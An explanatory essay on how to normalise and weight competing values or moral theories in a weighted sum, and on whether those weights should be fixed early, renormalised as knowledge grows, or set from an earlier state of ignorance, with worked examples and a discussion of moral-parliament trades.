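# When to fix the weights used to combine competing values

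## Combining values with weights, and why the date matters

In decision theory and ethics, the usual way to combine competing values is to add them up with weights. A competing value may be a moral theory that a person partly believes, one of several goods that a government pursues, or the interests of one member of a group. A utility function represents each value by assigning every outcome a number for how good it is by that value alone. The decision-maker multiplies each utility by a weight, adds the products and picks the option with the highest total.

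Most rules for setting the weights depend on what the decision-maker knows when applying them, such as which options are open and how likely different states of the world are. The same rule can therefore give different weights before and after a discovery, even if nobody's values have changed. Someone who adopts such a rule must also decide when to apply it. They could fix the weights now and keep them, recompute them as knowledge grows, or compute them as if from an earlier state of ignorance. These approaches differ most when a discovery could multiply the stakes for one value but not for another. For example, if what matters is the number of happy lives, far more is at stake in a universe with room for a great many people than in one with room for only a few.

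### Why utilities have no common unit

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a utility function from a person's preferences among lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. The preferences must rank every pair of lotteries consistently and without sudden jumps. They must also satisfy independence, which means that if the person prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't change the preference. Under these conditions, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

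Differences on such a scale have a definite meaning for one person, as the economist John Harsanyi explains in his encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008). A person gains more in moving from A to A′ than from B to B′ exactly when they prefer an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. But preferences fix everything about the scale except its zero and its unit. If U represents someone's preferences, so does aU + b, for any positive number a and any number b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature.

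The choice of zero doesn't affect how a sum ranks the options, since a constant added to one utility raises the total of every option equally. The choice of unit can change the ranking. If Alice's scale puts the park 2 units above the cinema and Bob's puts the cinema 3 units above the park, the sum favours the cinema by 1. Multiplying all of Alice's numbers by ten changes none of the choices she would make alone, but the sum then favours the park by 17.

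People compare the strength of each other's preferences all the time. Harsanyi's example is a man with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who asks which of his friends would enjoy it most. Harsanyi thought these judgments were fallible but meaningful, and saw real obstacles only in unusual cases, such as judging how much others enjoy an art form that one doesn't enjoy oneself.

We have less basis for comparing values between moral theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population. This is wrong according to average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by wellbeing per person, but required by total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum of wellbeing. Neither theory gives us a way to judge whether making the change is a greater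 wrong under the first than failing to make it is under the second, and several philosophers have concluded that such comparisons are never, or almost never, possible.

### The weighted sum and Harsanyi's theorem

With n values, the combined utility W of an option x is

W(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The best-known argument for this form is the aggregation theorem that Harsanyi (1955) published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets it out with three assumptions:

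- The ranking of lotteries by each value separately obeys expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of lotteries obeys it too.
- The overall ranking respects unanimity. If one lottery is at least as good as another by every value, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better by some value, it is better overall. Economists call this the Pareto condition, and a change that is better for at least one value and worse for none a Pareto improvement.

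It follows that a weighted sum of the separate utilities represents the overall ranking. First, unanimity covers ties, so two lotteries with the same expected utility by every value must tie overall. The overall worth of a lottery therefore depends only on its list of expected utilities, one for each value. Second, expected utility theory at the overall level requires an even mixture of two lotteries to be worth the midpoint between them, and likewise for every other proportion. Only a weighted sum of the expected utilities, give or take a constant, behaves this way. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) gives this argument formally.

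The sign of the weights depends on which unanimity condition one assumes, and Pivato lists the cases in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the overall ranking need only respect unanimous indifference, some weights may be zero or negative. The full Pareto condition makes them all positive. The weights are unique, apart from a common factor, if for each value there are two lotteries that it ranks differently and every other value ranks equally.

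The result is fairly robust. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that an overall ranking that only nearly satisfies the Pareto conditions is still close to a weighted sum, with an error of at most half the permitted violation. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extended the theorem to values that leave some options unranked. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, obtained weighted sums under a unanimity condition that applies even when some individuals reserve judgment. A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes all parties share the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2016) stress that the result does not carry over well when each party has its own.

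The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights, which is what matters most for the present question. Greaves points out that one can always absorb the weights into the units of the utilities and write the overall ranking as an unweighted sum. Choosing weights is then the same task as choosing units. In a related objection, which d'Aspremont and Mongin take up, the economist Amartya Sen argued that the theorem starts from one given set of utility functions, so its weights may depend on those functions, and that a formula whose weights change with the utilities is no longer a utilitarian rule. D'Aspremont and Mongin respond by letting the numerical scales vary while the preferences stay fixed, and by adding a condition of anonymity, under which it makes no difference which person has which utility. This yields equal weights, but equal weights on two scales are meaningful only if the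 scales already share a unit, and finding that unit is the original problem.

### Three rules for the unit

A normalisation is a rule that sets each value's unit from some statistical property of its utilities. It divides the utility function U by a number N:

- Range normalisation: N = max U − min U
- Variance normalisation: N = σ(U), the standard deviation of U
- Mean-max normalisation: N = max U − mean U

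The maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation are calculated over a set of options. If an option's outcome is uncertain, its utility is its expected utility. Each value's weight is 1/N, so a value with a wide spread gets a small weight. A value that rates all options the same needs no normalising, since it cannot affect the choice.

An example with three equally probable options shows how the rules differ. One value gives the options utilities of 0, 1 and 5, and another gives them 0, 4 and 5.

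| Rule | N for utilities 0, 1, 5 | N for utilities 0, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 5 | 5 |
| Variance | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Mean-max | 3 | 2 |

The two sets of utilities are mirror images, so range and variance normalisation give both values equal weight. Mean-max normalisation gives 1.5 times as much weight to the value for which most options are close to the best.

Range normalisation is the oldest of the three. Economists call it the zero-one rule, and the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge all such rules by a principle of equal say, under which theories a person finds equally credible should have equal influence on that person's decisions. They reject range normalisation because it depends only on the extremes of each scale. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives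 of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permissible and forbidden. Giving the two scales equal ranges makes one lie as bad on the absolutist scale as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one. Sophie would then be forbidden to lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her confidence in absolutism were only a millionth of one per cent.

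They choose variance normalisation and offer a geometric argument for it. With n options, a utility function is a list of n numbers and so a point in n-dimensional space. The functions that give every option the same value, and so have no influence, form a line through that space. The ordinary distance from a utility function to this line is proportional to its standard deviation, so equal variance puts every theory equally far from having no influence. As they acknowledge, the argument depends on the measure of distance. If distance is the largest gap on any single option, the same reasoning leads back to range normalisation.

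In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on the problem with the same three authors, finds the mean-max rule most appealing, because the gap between a random policy and the best one is what an agent with a single goal could hope to gain. He objects that variance normalisation can give a new answer when one possible world is split into two that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of ink in a proposal. Range and mean-max normalisation avoid this problem, but only range normalisation is also unaffected by adding a duplicate of an existing option. In a later post, *Best utility normalisation method to date* (2019), Armstrong fixed the mean-max rule's problem with duplicates by replacing the random policy with a lottery among the policies that are best for each value. The drawbacks are that each value's unit now depends on which other values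 are present, and that a value with high credence benefits twice.

### Credence and scale

When the competing values are moral theories, a further number enters the sum. Credence is the probability that an agent gives to a theory's being right. With credences c₁ to cₙ and divisors N₁ to Nₙ, the agent maximises

W(x) = c₁U₁(x)/N₁ + c₂U₂(x)/N₂ + … + cₙUₙ(x)/Nₙ

Credence and scale are easy to confuse because each multiplies the utility, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that the choice of scale can overwhelm the credences. Suppose an agent has much more credence in average than in total utilitarianism, and the scales are set so that the two theories agree about the stakes in a world with one inhabitant. In a world of billions, the stakes are then so much larger for total utilitarianism that it settles almost every decision about population. If the scales are instead set so that the theories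 agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism settles almost every such decision, even for an agent who thinks it much less likely than total utilitarianism.

Different kinds of evidence affect the two numbers. A philosophical argument may change an agent's credence in total utilitarianism. A measurement of the size of the universe changes how much is at stake under the theory, and therefore the divisor N, without being an argument for or against the theory. When the competing values belong to different people, there is no credence, and the corresponding number is the share each person has a claim to.

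Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report an objection to giving theories equal say. It holds that we owe fairness to people, not theories, and that if a theory counts a situation as low in stakes, the sum should reflect that. The three of them disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They are more confident in using it to keep extreme theories from dominating a decision, or to build a common scale when there is no fact about which scale is the true one.

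### Why a normalisation has a date

Every normalisation takes a set of options and a probability distribution as inputs. Both belong to a particular moment, and so does the result.

A value's weight depends on which options are counted. If the set with utilities 0, 1 and 5 loses its best option, the range falls from 5 to 1 and the value's weight grows fivefold. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish narrow normalisation, which uses only the options in the decision at hand, from broad normalisation, which uses all the options the agent might ever face. Narrow normalisation can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A, because the units change with each pair of options. It also makes every decision equally important according to every theory. Broad normalisation avoids both faults, but it needs probabilities for the decisions the agent may face.

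All three rules use probabilities to calculate the expected utility of each option. The mean and the standard deviation also require a probability for each option itself, so that a common option counts for more than a rare one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that if an agent bases these option probabilities on its current beliefs, the units shift whenever it learns something or makes a decision. In their view, whether that is a defect depends on what the normalisation is for. It should be the same in every decision if it is meant to report how two theories really compare, but if it is only a device for reaching a fair compromise, keeping it constant needs some other justification.

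Economists distinguish three stages at which an arrangement can be judged. Ex ante means before anyone has learned anything relevant, interim means after each party has learned its own position, and ex post means after everything is known. Two farmers who share a well might agree on how to divide the water before the season (ex ante), after each has inspected only his own field (interim), or when both harvests are in (ex post). Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six notions of efficiency, which differ in the stage of judgment and in whether they allow for people's incentives to misreport what they know. The Pareto condition also depends on the stage, since Mongin and Pivato distinguish unanimity about prospects, before the uncertainty resolves, from unanimity about outcomes, after it has.

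### The two-world example

A simple case illustrates the effect of the date. An agent has one unit of effort to divide between two values. Value A grows with the size of the world, as in total utilitarianism, and value B does not. The agent does not yet know whether the world is small or large, and each has probability 1/2. It has equal credence in the two values, so credence plays no part in what follows.

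| | Small world | Large world | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort for A, measured by A | 1 | 99 | 50 |
| Full effort for B, measured by B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Utility is proportional to effort, so half the effort for A gives half of A's figure, and no effort gives 0. The example is based on an objection Wei Dai raised in a comment on Armstrong's 2019 post. Dai asked what happens if someone normalises utilities while uncertain how big the universe is and later learns its size.

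Before the size is known, A's expected utility runs from 0, with no effort, to (1 + 99)/2 = 50, with full effort. B's runs from 0 to 1. Range normalisation therefore divides A by 50 and B by 1, and the combined utility is

W = U_A/50 + U_B

A full unit of effort for either value now adds 1 to the expected total. If the agent chooses a single division of effort in advance, both expected utilities rise linearly with the effort spent, so variance and mean-max normalisation would also set A's divisor at 50 times B's. The choice among the three rules therefore makes no difference at this stage.

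### Three dates for the weights

Early fixing means setting the weights once, using present knowledge, and keeping them. In the example, the agent divides A by 50 today and keeps dividing by 50 whatever it learns about the size of the world. A value's effective weight, meaning its influence on the choice at hand, can still change, because it depends on how much the available options differ on that value as well as on the fixed weight. What the agent learns can change how much an hour of effort achieves for A, which changes A's effective weight even though the divisor stays at 50.

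Renormalising means applying the rule again whenever the agent's knowledge or options change. The rule stays the same, but the weights can change. If the agent learned the size of the world, it would recalculate the ranges of A and B for the world it is in and discard the earlier divisors. It might renormalise after every piece of news or at set intervals.

Counterfactual normalising means setting the weights as the agent would have set them in an earlier or imagined state of ignorance. An agent that first thinks about weights after learning the size of the world can still ask what the weights would have been when both sizes were equally likely, and divide A by 50 on that ground. Dai describes this kind of reasoning in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), in which a total utilitarian might conclude that they should once have traded away influence in a universe like ours for influence in much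 larger ones, and that it is rational to act as if they had. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reach a similar procedure by a different argument. They propose computing the units from the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would assign before any evidence, which later learning cannot alter. The agent can also imagine knowing even less, as behind the veil of ignorance, where the parties choose terms without knowing facts that would favour one of them.

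## How the weights move as knowledge grows

A normalisation can go out of date when the agent learns news about the world, loses options, gains or loses power, or finishes a calculation. Each of these can change how much is at stake for a value, and so change the divisor N. The weights then change too under renormalising, but only the effective weights change under early fixing.

### News about the world

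The two-world example is based on an objection Dai made to Armstrong in a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date*. Dai predicted that an agent that keeps its weights after learning the size of the universe, or getting evidence about it, would put almost all its effort into total utilitarianism if the universe turned out bigger than expected, and almost none if it turned out smaller.

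In the two-world example, the agent divides A by 50 and B by 1. If the world is large, full effort for A adds 99/50 = 1.98 to the total and full effort for B adds 1, so all the effort goes to A. If the world is small, full effort for A adds only 0.02, so all the effort goes to B. Weak evidence can have the same effect as certainty, because if p is the probability of the large world, full effort for A adds (1 + 98p)/50 on average, which is more than 1 as soon as p is above 1/2. The effort shifts abruptly because both utilities rise in proportion to it. With diminishing returns, it would shift more gradually.

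Renormalising leads to the opposite result. Once the agent knows the size, it divides A by 1 or by 99, so full effort for either value again adds 1. The agent then splits its effort the same way whichever size it learns, even though effort for A achieves 99 times as much, by A's own measure, in the large world as in the small one.

### Options that close with time

Dai had already raised the question of timing in January 2019, in comments on Armstrong's post *Synthesising divergent preferences*. The post sketches how an AI might use range normalisation to combine one person's conflicting views about population ethics into a single utility function. Dai asked Armstrong to choose between renormalising, early fixing and counterfactual normalising. Armstrong answered that the process is time-inconsistent, so one should do it only once, at a specific time. Dai replied that we would then almost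 certainly regret having done it, and that this strongly suggested something was wrong with the idea.

Armstrong responded with an example in which the weights move even though nobody learns anything surprising. Utility u will become 0 or 1 within the next day, and after that no action or observation can change it by more than 10⁻¹⁰. Utility v becomes 1 if the person takes the same action every day for ten years, and is 0 otherwise. If the person can bring about either result for u, both ranges are 1 today and the two utilities get equal weight.

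Two days later, the range of u is at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so renormalising multiplies its weight by at least five billion. If the person has kept up the daily action, the range of v is still 1, and the part of u still open now counts for as much as the whole ten-year project. If a missed day has put v out of reach, its range is 0 and it has no influence.

Armstrong thought that any normalisation based on differences in future expected value would behave like this. One could normalise at an idealised moment in the past, as a sort of veil of ignorance, but in his view that is just picking another time, real or imagined. He added that "regret" has an unusual meaning here, because the conflict is between different weightings of preferences the person already holds.

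The example is a stronger objection to renormalising than to early fixing, since u gets its huge weight only because the important choice about it is over. Broad normalisation, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer, would lessen the problem by keeping the first day's choice in the set of options. Dai's ideal was to keep our options open rather than commit to any process, and to use normalisation as a second-best solution if time or competition forced a choice.

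### Changes in the agent's power

A value's range depends on what the agent can do. Dai asked whether Armstrong meant the best policy a human could realistically follow or the best policy without such limits. Armstrong first said that either would work.

Dai showed that the two readings give very different weights. Under total hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only the sum of pleasure minus pain, the best unlimited policy is to take over the universe and turn it into matter that produces as much pleasure as possible. Realistically, a person might control one eight-billionth of the universe, so the unlimited range is 8 billion times the realistic one. For a utility with strongly diminishing returns, the unlimited range might be only 2 or 100 times the realistic one. Moving from the realistic to the unlimited reading would therefore cut the weight of total hedonic utilitarianism, relative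 to the other utility, by a factor of 80 million to 4 billion.

Armstrong withdrew his answer and chose the realistic reading, which compares the best and the worst that the person could do. Dai then asked whether "the person" meant the one whose values we are combining, a typical human, or the most capable human alive. He found it strange that an AI would derive different values from two people who differed only in ability. Armstrong accepted this implication. The range is supposed to capture the full effect of the person switching from opposing a utility to maximising it, and that effect is huge if the person is about to program an AI.

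The same issue arises for a single agent whose resources grow. Suppose one utility equals the resources spent on it and a second equals the square root of the resources spent on it. With one unit of resources, both ranges are 1, and the sum with equal weights is highest when the first value gets 3/4 of a unit and the second gets 1/4. If the agent later has 100 units and keeps its old weights, the second value still gets 1/4 of a unit, and all the added resources go to the first, which has constant returns. If the agent renormalises, it divides the first utility by 100 and the second by 10, and the best division is 75 units to 25, the same shares as before.

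A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested avoiding such remote extremes by setting the value of one extra dollar to be the same for every theory. But the weights then depend on current spending, and the commenter pointed out that this creates a vicious circle. Suppose a theory's utility is the logarithm of the dollars spent on it. When the agent spends less on the theory, an extra dollar achieves more, so the theory's weight falls and the agent spends even less, until in the limit the theory gets nothing.

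### Results of calculation

An agent can also learn facts that it could in principle have worked out before. Uncertainty about such facts is called logical uncertainty. Dai's question about timing covered logical facts used to calculate expected utility, as well as facts about the universe. To find a value's range, for example, the agent has to find the best policy for that value, which may take more computation than it has available. If it later discovers a policy that doubles A's range, renormalising halves A's weight, although the world and the available options haven't changed. The size of the world might also depend on a mathematical fact, such as a distant digit of pi.

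Thinking through an ethical argument can also change a weight. In Armstrong's post, a person has a vague preference for total utilitarianism and some egalitarian preferences. The AI predicts how they would respond to the mere addition argument, which starts from the idea that adding people with good lives can't make things worse and leads towards a huge population with lives barely worth living. The person would accept the argument's logic, so total utilitarianism gains weight. Armstrong notes that the argument would have added nothing if he had tested it against a different mixture of the person's preferences, and that it matters which hypothetical arguments come before the weights are fixed. The argument changes how strongly the person holds a value, not the value's unit, so fixing the unit would not prevent the shift.

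### Measuring against a random dictator

Dai's objection about the size of the universe was a response to Armstrong's 2019 rule, which replaces the random policy with a lottery among the values' best policies. Armstrong called it random-dictator normalisation. Each value's chance of winning the lottery is its credence, and the divisor for value i is the difference between what it could achieve under its own best policy and what it would expect from the lottery:

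Nᵢ = E[Uᵢ | best policy for i] − E[Uᵢ | random dictator]

Unlike a random policy, the lottery never includes an option that every value rejects.

The agent doesn't follow the lottery, and the weighted sum can favour compromises that no dictator would choose. Suppose there are n equally credible values. Each assigns 1 to its own favourite option, 1/2 to a second choice they all share, and 0 to everything else. The shared option's weighted score is n/2 times that of any favourite, so it wins whenever there are more than two values.

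The main problem is that credence counts twice. Suppose one value has credence 9/10 and another has 1/10, and each gets 1 from its own best policy and 0 from the other's. The lottery gives the first value 0.9 on average and the second 0.1, so their divisors are 0.1 and 0.9. Dividing each credence by its divisor gives weights of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and 0.1/0.9 = 0.111, a ratio of 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Ten equally credible values would produce the same imbalance if nine of them agreed completely. Using the square root of each credence would reduce the effect, but Armstrong found that such fixes cause discontinuities when a credence approaches zero or two utilities become alike.

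Double counting also exaggerates the effect of moral arguments for an agent that renormalises. If an argument raises one credence from 1/2 to 9/10, the ratio of weights in this example moves from 1 to 81. The rule doesn't help with Dai's objection either. In the two-world example, the lottery gives each value half of what it would get from full effort, so the divisors are 25 and 0.5. A's divisor is still 50 times B's, and the agent's effort still swings from one value to the other when it learns the size of the world.

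### Normalising separately for each state

In reply to Dai, Armstrong suggested a separate normalisation for each possible state of the world. Let X be the uncertain quantity and let N(x) be the gap between two policies, such as the best policy for a value and the random dictator, when X = x. The usual divisor is the average of these gaps, weighted by probability:

N = Σ P(X = x) N(x)

Under the new proposal, the agent divides the utility by N(x) in the state where X = x. If the divisor is the range, then in the two-world example A's divisor is 1 in the small world and 99 in the large one. Full effort for A or B then adds 1 in either world. Learning the world's size doesn't change the weights, because they already depended on it.

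Armstrong saw a difficulty in the procedure's use of division, which makes the expectation of U/N(x) different from the expectation of U/N. He also noted that total utilitarianism gets less weight in large universes and more in small ones, and asked whether there was an obvious improvement.

The procedure also changes how A ranks risky plans. By A's own measure, a plan to work for A only if the world is large has an expected utility of 49.5, and a plan to work for A only if it is small has an expected utility of 0.5. After state-by-state normalisation, both score 0.5. This normalisation multiplies A's utility function by different numbers in different states, which, unlike a change of unit, changes the preferences it represents. The proposal keeps the division of effort stable, but it ignores A's view that the large world matters more.

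### Why the drift depends on the unit

We might hope to measure how far weights will drift by comparing the weight now with the average weight after the news. The answer depends on which value supplies the unit. Here are the relative weights under range normalisation in the two-world example:

| | Now | If the world is small | If the world is large | Average after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
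| A's weight when B's is 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0101 | 0.505 |
| B's weight when A's is 1 | 50 | 1 | 99 | 50 |

The agent should expect A's weight to rise about 25-fold when measured in B-units, but should expect no change in B's weight when measured in A-units. Both rows describe the same agent, rule and news. They differ because of Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the reciprocals is greater than the reciprocal of the average unless the numbers are all equal.

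A predicted rise in the average weight is therefore not evidence that renormalising favours A. Looking at each world separately is better, because the choice of unit then makes no difference. A's weight relative to B's rises fifty-fold if the world is small and falls by nearly half if it is large.

### The two-envelopes problem for moral weights

The same dependence on units appears in an old puzzle about money. One envelope contains twice as much as another, and a player picks one without looking inside. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain half or twice as much, so switching appears to be worth ½ × ½ + ½ × 2 = 1.25 times the amount in hand. But by the same argument, the player should then switch back. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, describes a common diagnosis, that "the amount in hand" doesn't refer to a constant sum. If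 the envelopes contain $10 and $20, the player gains $10 by switching from the smaller amount and loses $10 by switching from the larger, so counting in dollars removes the paradox.

Brian Tomasik described a moral version in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. Two elephants and a human are about to suffer, and we can spare either the human or both elephants. For the sake of the example, an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. We give equal credence to the view that all individuals count equally and the view that they count in proportion to their neurons. If we set the value of helping the human at 1, helping the elephants is worth 2 on the first view and 1/2 on the second, for an average of 1.25. If we instead set the value of helping the elephants at 1, helping the human is worth 1/2 or 2, which also averages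 1.25, so whichever option we use as the unit, the other looks better.

Tomasik argues that this problem has a solution when the uncertainty is factual, but not when it is moral. Suppose a single utility function counts the firing of certain neurons, and a human scores 1 while two elephants are equally likely to score 1/2 or 2. The elephants' expected score is 1.25, so helping the human instead would lose 0.25. With two moral views, there are two utility functions and no common unit. If we take the view that scores the elephants at 1/2 and multiply its numbers by 1,000, helping the human has the higher expected value, 500.5 compared with 251 for helping the elephants.

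Holden Karnofsky faced the same problem in a 2018 post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy about how to divide philanthropic funds between people and animals. He compared one view, on which a chicken has at least 1% of a human's moral weight, with another, on which it has none. If value is measured in improved human lives, even 10% credence in the first view makes a chicken worth at least 0.1% of a human. This would probably direct a great deal of money to animals, since campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If value is measured in improved chicken lives, a human is worth at most 100 units on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so 10% credence in the second view has much the same effect as certainty.

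### Proposed solutions

Range normalisation provides one answer. In the elephant case, the best outcome is that nobody suffers and the worst is that all three do. Helping the elephants achieves two-thirds of the possible improvement on the first view and one-third on the second, and helping the human achieves the reverse, so the two options tie. Tomasik doesn't accept this as a general rule. Someone who followed it while unsure whether to care only about themselves or about all animals would probably act selfishly, because it is much easier to achieve a large part of one's own possible welfare than of everyone's. He prefers to imagine a moral parliament, in which factions representing each view bargain and share resources.

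Karnofsky's solution also avoids a common unit. He found the human unit more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing it. He proposed dividing the money into separate funds, each following one worldview and judging grants by its own standards. He expected to adjust the division over time, so this approach still leaves open when to set the shares.

Michael St. Jules argues for the human unit in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024). We value our own experiences directly, and a migraine doesn't become better or worse when we learn how many neurons we have. We understand the suffering of chickens only by comparison with our own, so a discovery about consciousness should change the value we give to chickens and not the value we give to humans. The chicken unit also has a technical problem, because if chickens might have no moral weight, calculating a human's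 expected weight in chicken units involves dividing by zero.

St. Jules accepts that this argument doesn't give one fixed point for every comparison. Someone may be unsure whether a certain pain matters twice or half as much as an unfulfilled preference, and the paradox then arises again within human welfare. He suggests calculating separately from each reference point, then combining the results through a moral parliament or, where we know how the reference points compare, a weighted sum. He also considers intelligent aliens who agree with us about the probabilities but use their own suffering as the unit. They would give us more weight than we give ourselves, and we would do the same for them. He defends this disagreement by arguing that each side has direct knowledge only of its own experience.

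Shiller uses a similar argument to defend the Moral Weights Project at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which estimated the capacity for welfare of several farmed species. The project assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter, so most of its uncertainty is about facts. It can therefore set human capacity at 1 throughout. More generally, he points out that learning a ratio doesn't tell us which of its two terms to revise. Suppose a donation to one charity is equally likely to do ten times or half as much good as a donation to another. If we hold the first charity's value at 1, the second is worth 0.1 or 2, and its average of 1.05 makes it the better choice. If we hold the second at 1, the first is worth 10 or 0.5, and its average of 5.25 makes the first the better choice.

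In the two-world example, the equivalent solution would be to find something that A and B both value for the same reason, such as the welfare of one existing person. The agent could use it to set an exchange rate between A and B that would not change as the agent learned about the size of the world. But this rate would not limit A's influence, so it would bring back the dominance by one value that normalisation was meant to prevent. If the shared reference point made the units in the original table equal, the two values would tie in the small world and A would win by 99 to 1 in the large one.

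## What every value can gain from an agreement made before the facts are known

The swing in effort under early fixing, which Dai presented as an objection, can also be part of a trade. In the two-world example, A has far more at stake in the large world than in the small one, while B has the same at stake in both. Before learning the world's size, the agent can therefore commit to giving B A's share of the small world in exchange for a larger share of the large world for A, and both values can gain in expectation.

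### Tom and Eve

Dai described such an exchange between two imaginary people in 2014. Tom is a total utilitarian who values the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mainly about her own near future. Neither knows how much computation the universe can support, which stands in for how much the long run has to offer. They think the limit is equally likely to be 10¹²⁰ operations, Dai's rough figure for a universe like ours, or at least 3↑↑↑3. The latter is a tower of powers (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing more than seven trillion 3s.

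Under the deal, Tom gives Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is the smaller one, and Eve gives Tom $100,000 if it is the larger one.

| | Smaller universe | Larger universe | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | +$1,000,000 | −$100,000 | +$450,000 |
| Tom | −$1,000,000 | +$100,000 | −$450,000 |

Tom loses money on average, but he values money for what it can do for the future. If every dollar he spends in a given universe does the same amount of good, he gains from the deal as long as a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the larger universe as in the smaller. Dai's figures are illustrative, and Tom would accept far worse terms with universes this different in size. Eve gains because a dollar is worth the same to her in either universe.

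Tom and Eve agree about the odds and differ only in where they most want the money, whereas people often make ordinary bets because they disagree about the odds.

### The moral parliament

Many people find both Tom's and Eve's outlooks partly convincing, so both sides of the deal can exist within one person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that such a person should act as if the moral theories they find plausible had seats in an internal parliament, and he developed the idea with Toby Ord. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives a fuller account, in which each theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, for example by trading votes on one motion for votes on another, and then vote.

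Newberry and Ord suggest a voting rule in which the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will settle the matter, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to offer a small minority a compromise. But the person then takes the option with the most votes, which avoids the risk of drawing one that almost every delegate rejects. Because each theory's number of delegates depends only on the person's credence in it, a theory gets no extra power from implying that every decision is enormously important, and nobody has to find a common unit for the theories' utilities.

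Dai saw that such delegates would make the same kind of deal as Tom and Eve, but with votes instead of money. Some of them care greatly about astronomical waste, the value lost when resources that could have supported vast future populations go unused. When the universe still seemed capable of unlimited computation, these delegates would have traded their votes in universes like ours for votes in much larger ones. Our universe now appears to be one of the small ones. Dai concluded that delegates who care little about astronomical waste would therefore control his parliament today, although the argument does not lower his credence in the theories that lost their votes.

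Five years later, Dai called this a central open problem for the moral parliament in a reply to richard_ngo's Effective Altruism Forum question, *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* (2019). He thought it strange that philosophers had written so little about it. Another commenter proposed giving all delegates the same discount rate, the rate at which they reduce the importance of later benefits, but suspected that the problem could return in another form. The two-world example confirms this, since it doesn't involve discounting.

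Commenters on the original post also objected that a person may be unable to keep their side of the bargain. Someone who learns that the universe is small can easily do less for the distant future, but someone who learns that it is vast may not be able to do much more, because a drastic cut in their standard of living could make them less productive for years. The long-term theories would then give up influence in small universes and receive little in return.

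The other objection was that no imaginary deal is needed. On this view, a philanthropist who had planned to divide money equally between short-term and long-term causes, and who then learns that the universe is vast, should move money to the long-term causes because they now do more good. That follows if the weights are fixed early, but not if they are renormalised, so the philanthropist still needs a reason to keep the old weights. The gains from trade could provide one. This leaves open whether a deal that nobody made can bind anyone, and in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* Dai accepted that a total utilitarian might reject the argument.

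### The gains in the two-world example

To measure the gains, we need to know what each value would get without an agreement. If the agent renormalises after learning the size of the world, every division of effort scores equally well, and an even split is the natural choice for an agent with equal credence in the two values. According to Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, dividing their money in proportion to their credences.

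| Plan | A's share of effort, small world | A's share of effort, large world | Expected utility for A | Expected utility for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split after learning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Early range weights | 0 | 1 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| Negotiated plan | 0 | 0.9 | 44.55 | 0.55 |

The even split gives A 0.5 in the small world and 49.5 in the large one, for an expected utility of 25. Early range weights give A nothing in the small world and 99 in the large one, which raises its expected utility to 49.5. They give B 1 in the small world and nothing in the large one, for an expected utility of 0.5, the same as under the even split. Early fixing is therefore a Pareto improvement on the even split, but all the gain goes to A.

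The negotiated plan leaves B a tenth of the effort in the large world. A's expected utility is then ½ × 0.9 × 99 = 44.55, and B's is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55, so both values do better than under the even split. The improvement comes from shifting effort toward B in the small world and toward A in the large one. Moving 0.1 units of effort from A to B in the small world and 0.1 units from B to A in the large one leaves B's expected utility unchanged and raises A's by ½ × 0.1 × (99 − 1) = 4.9. The agent can repeat this exchange until A has no share of the effort in the small world.

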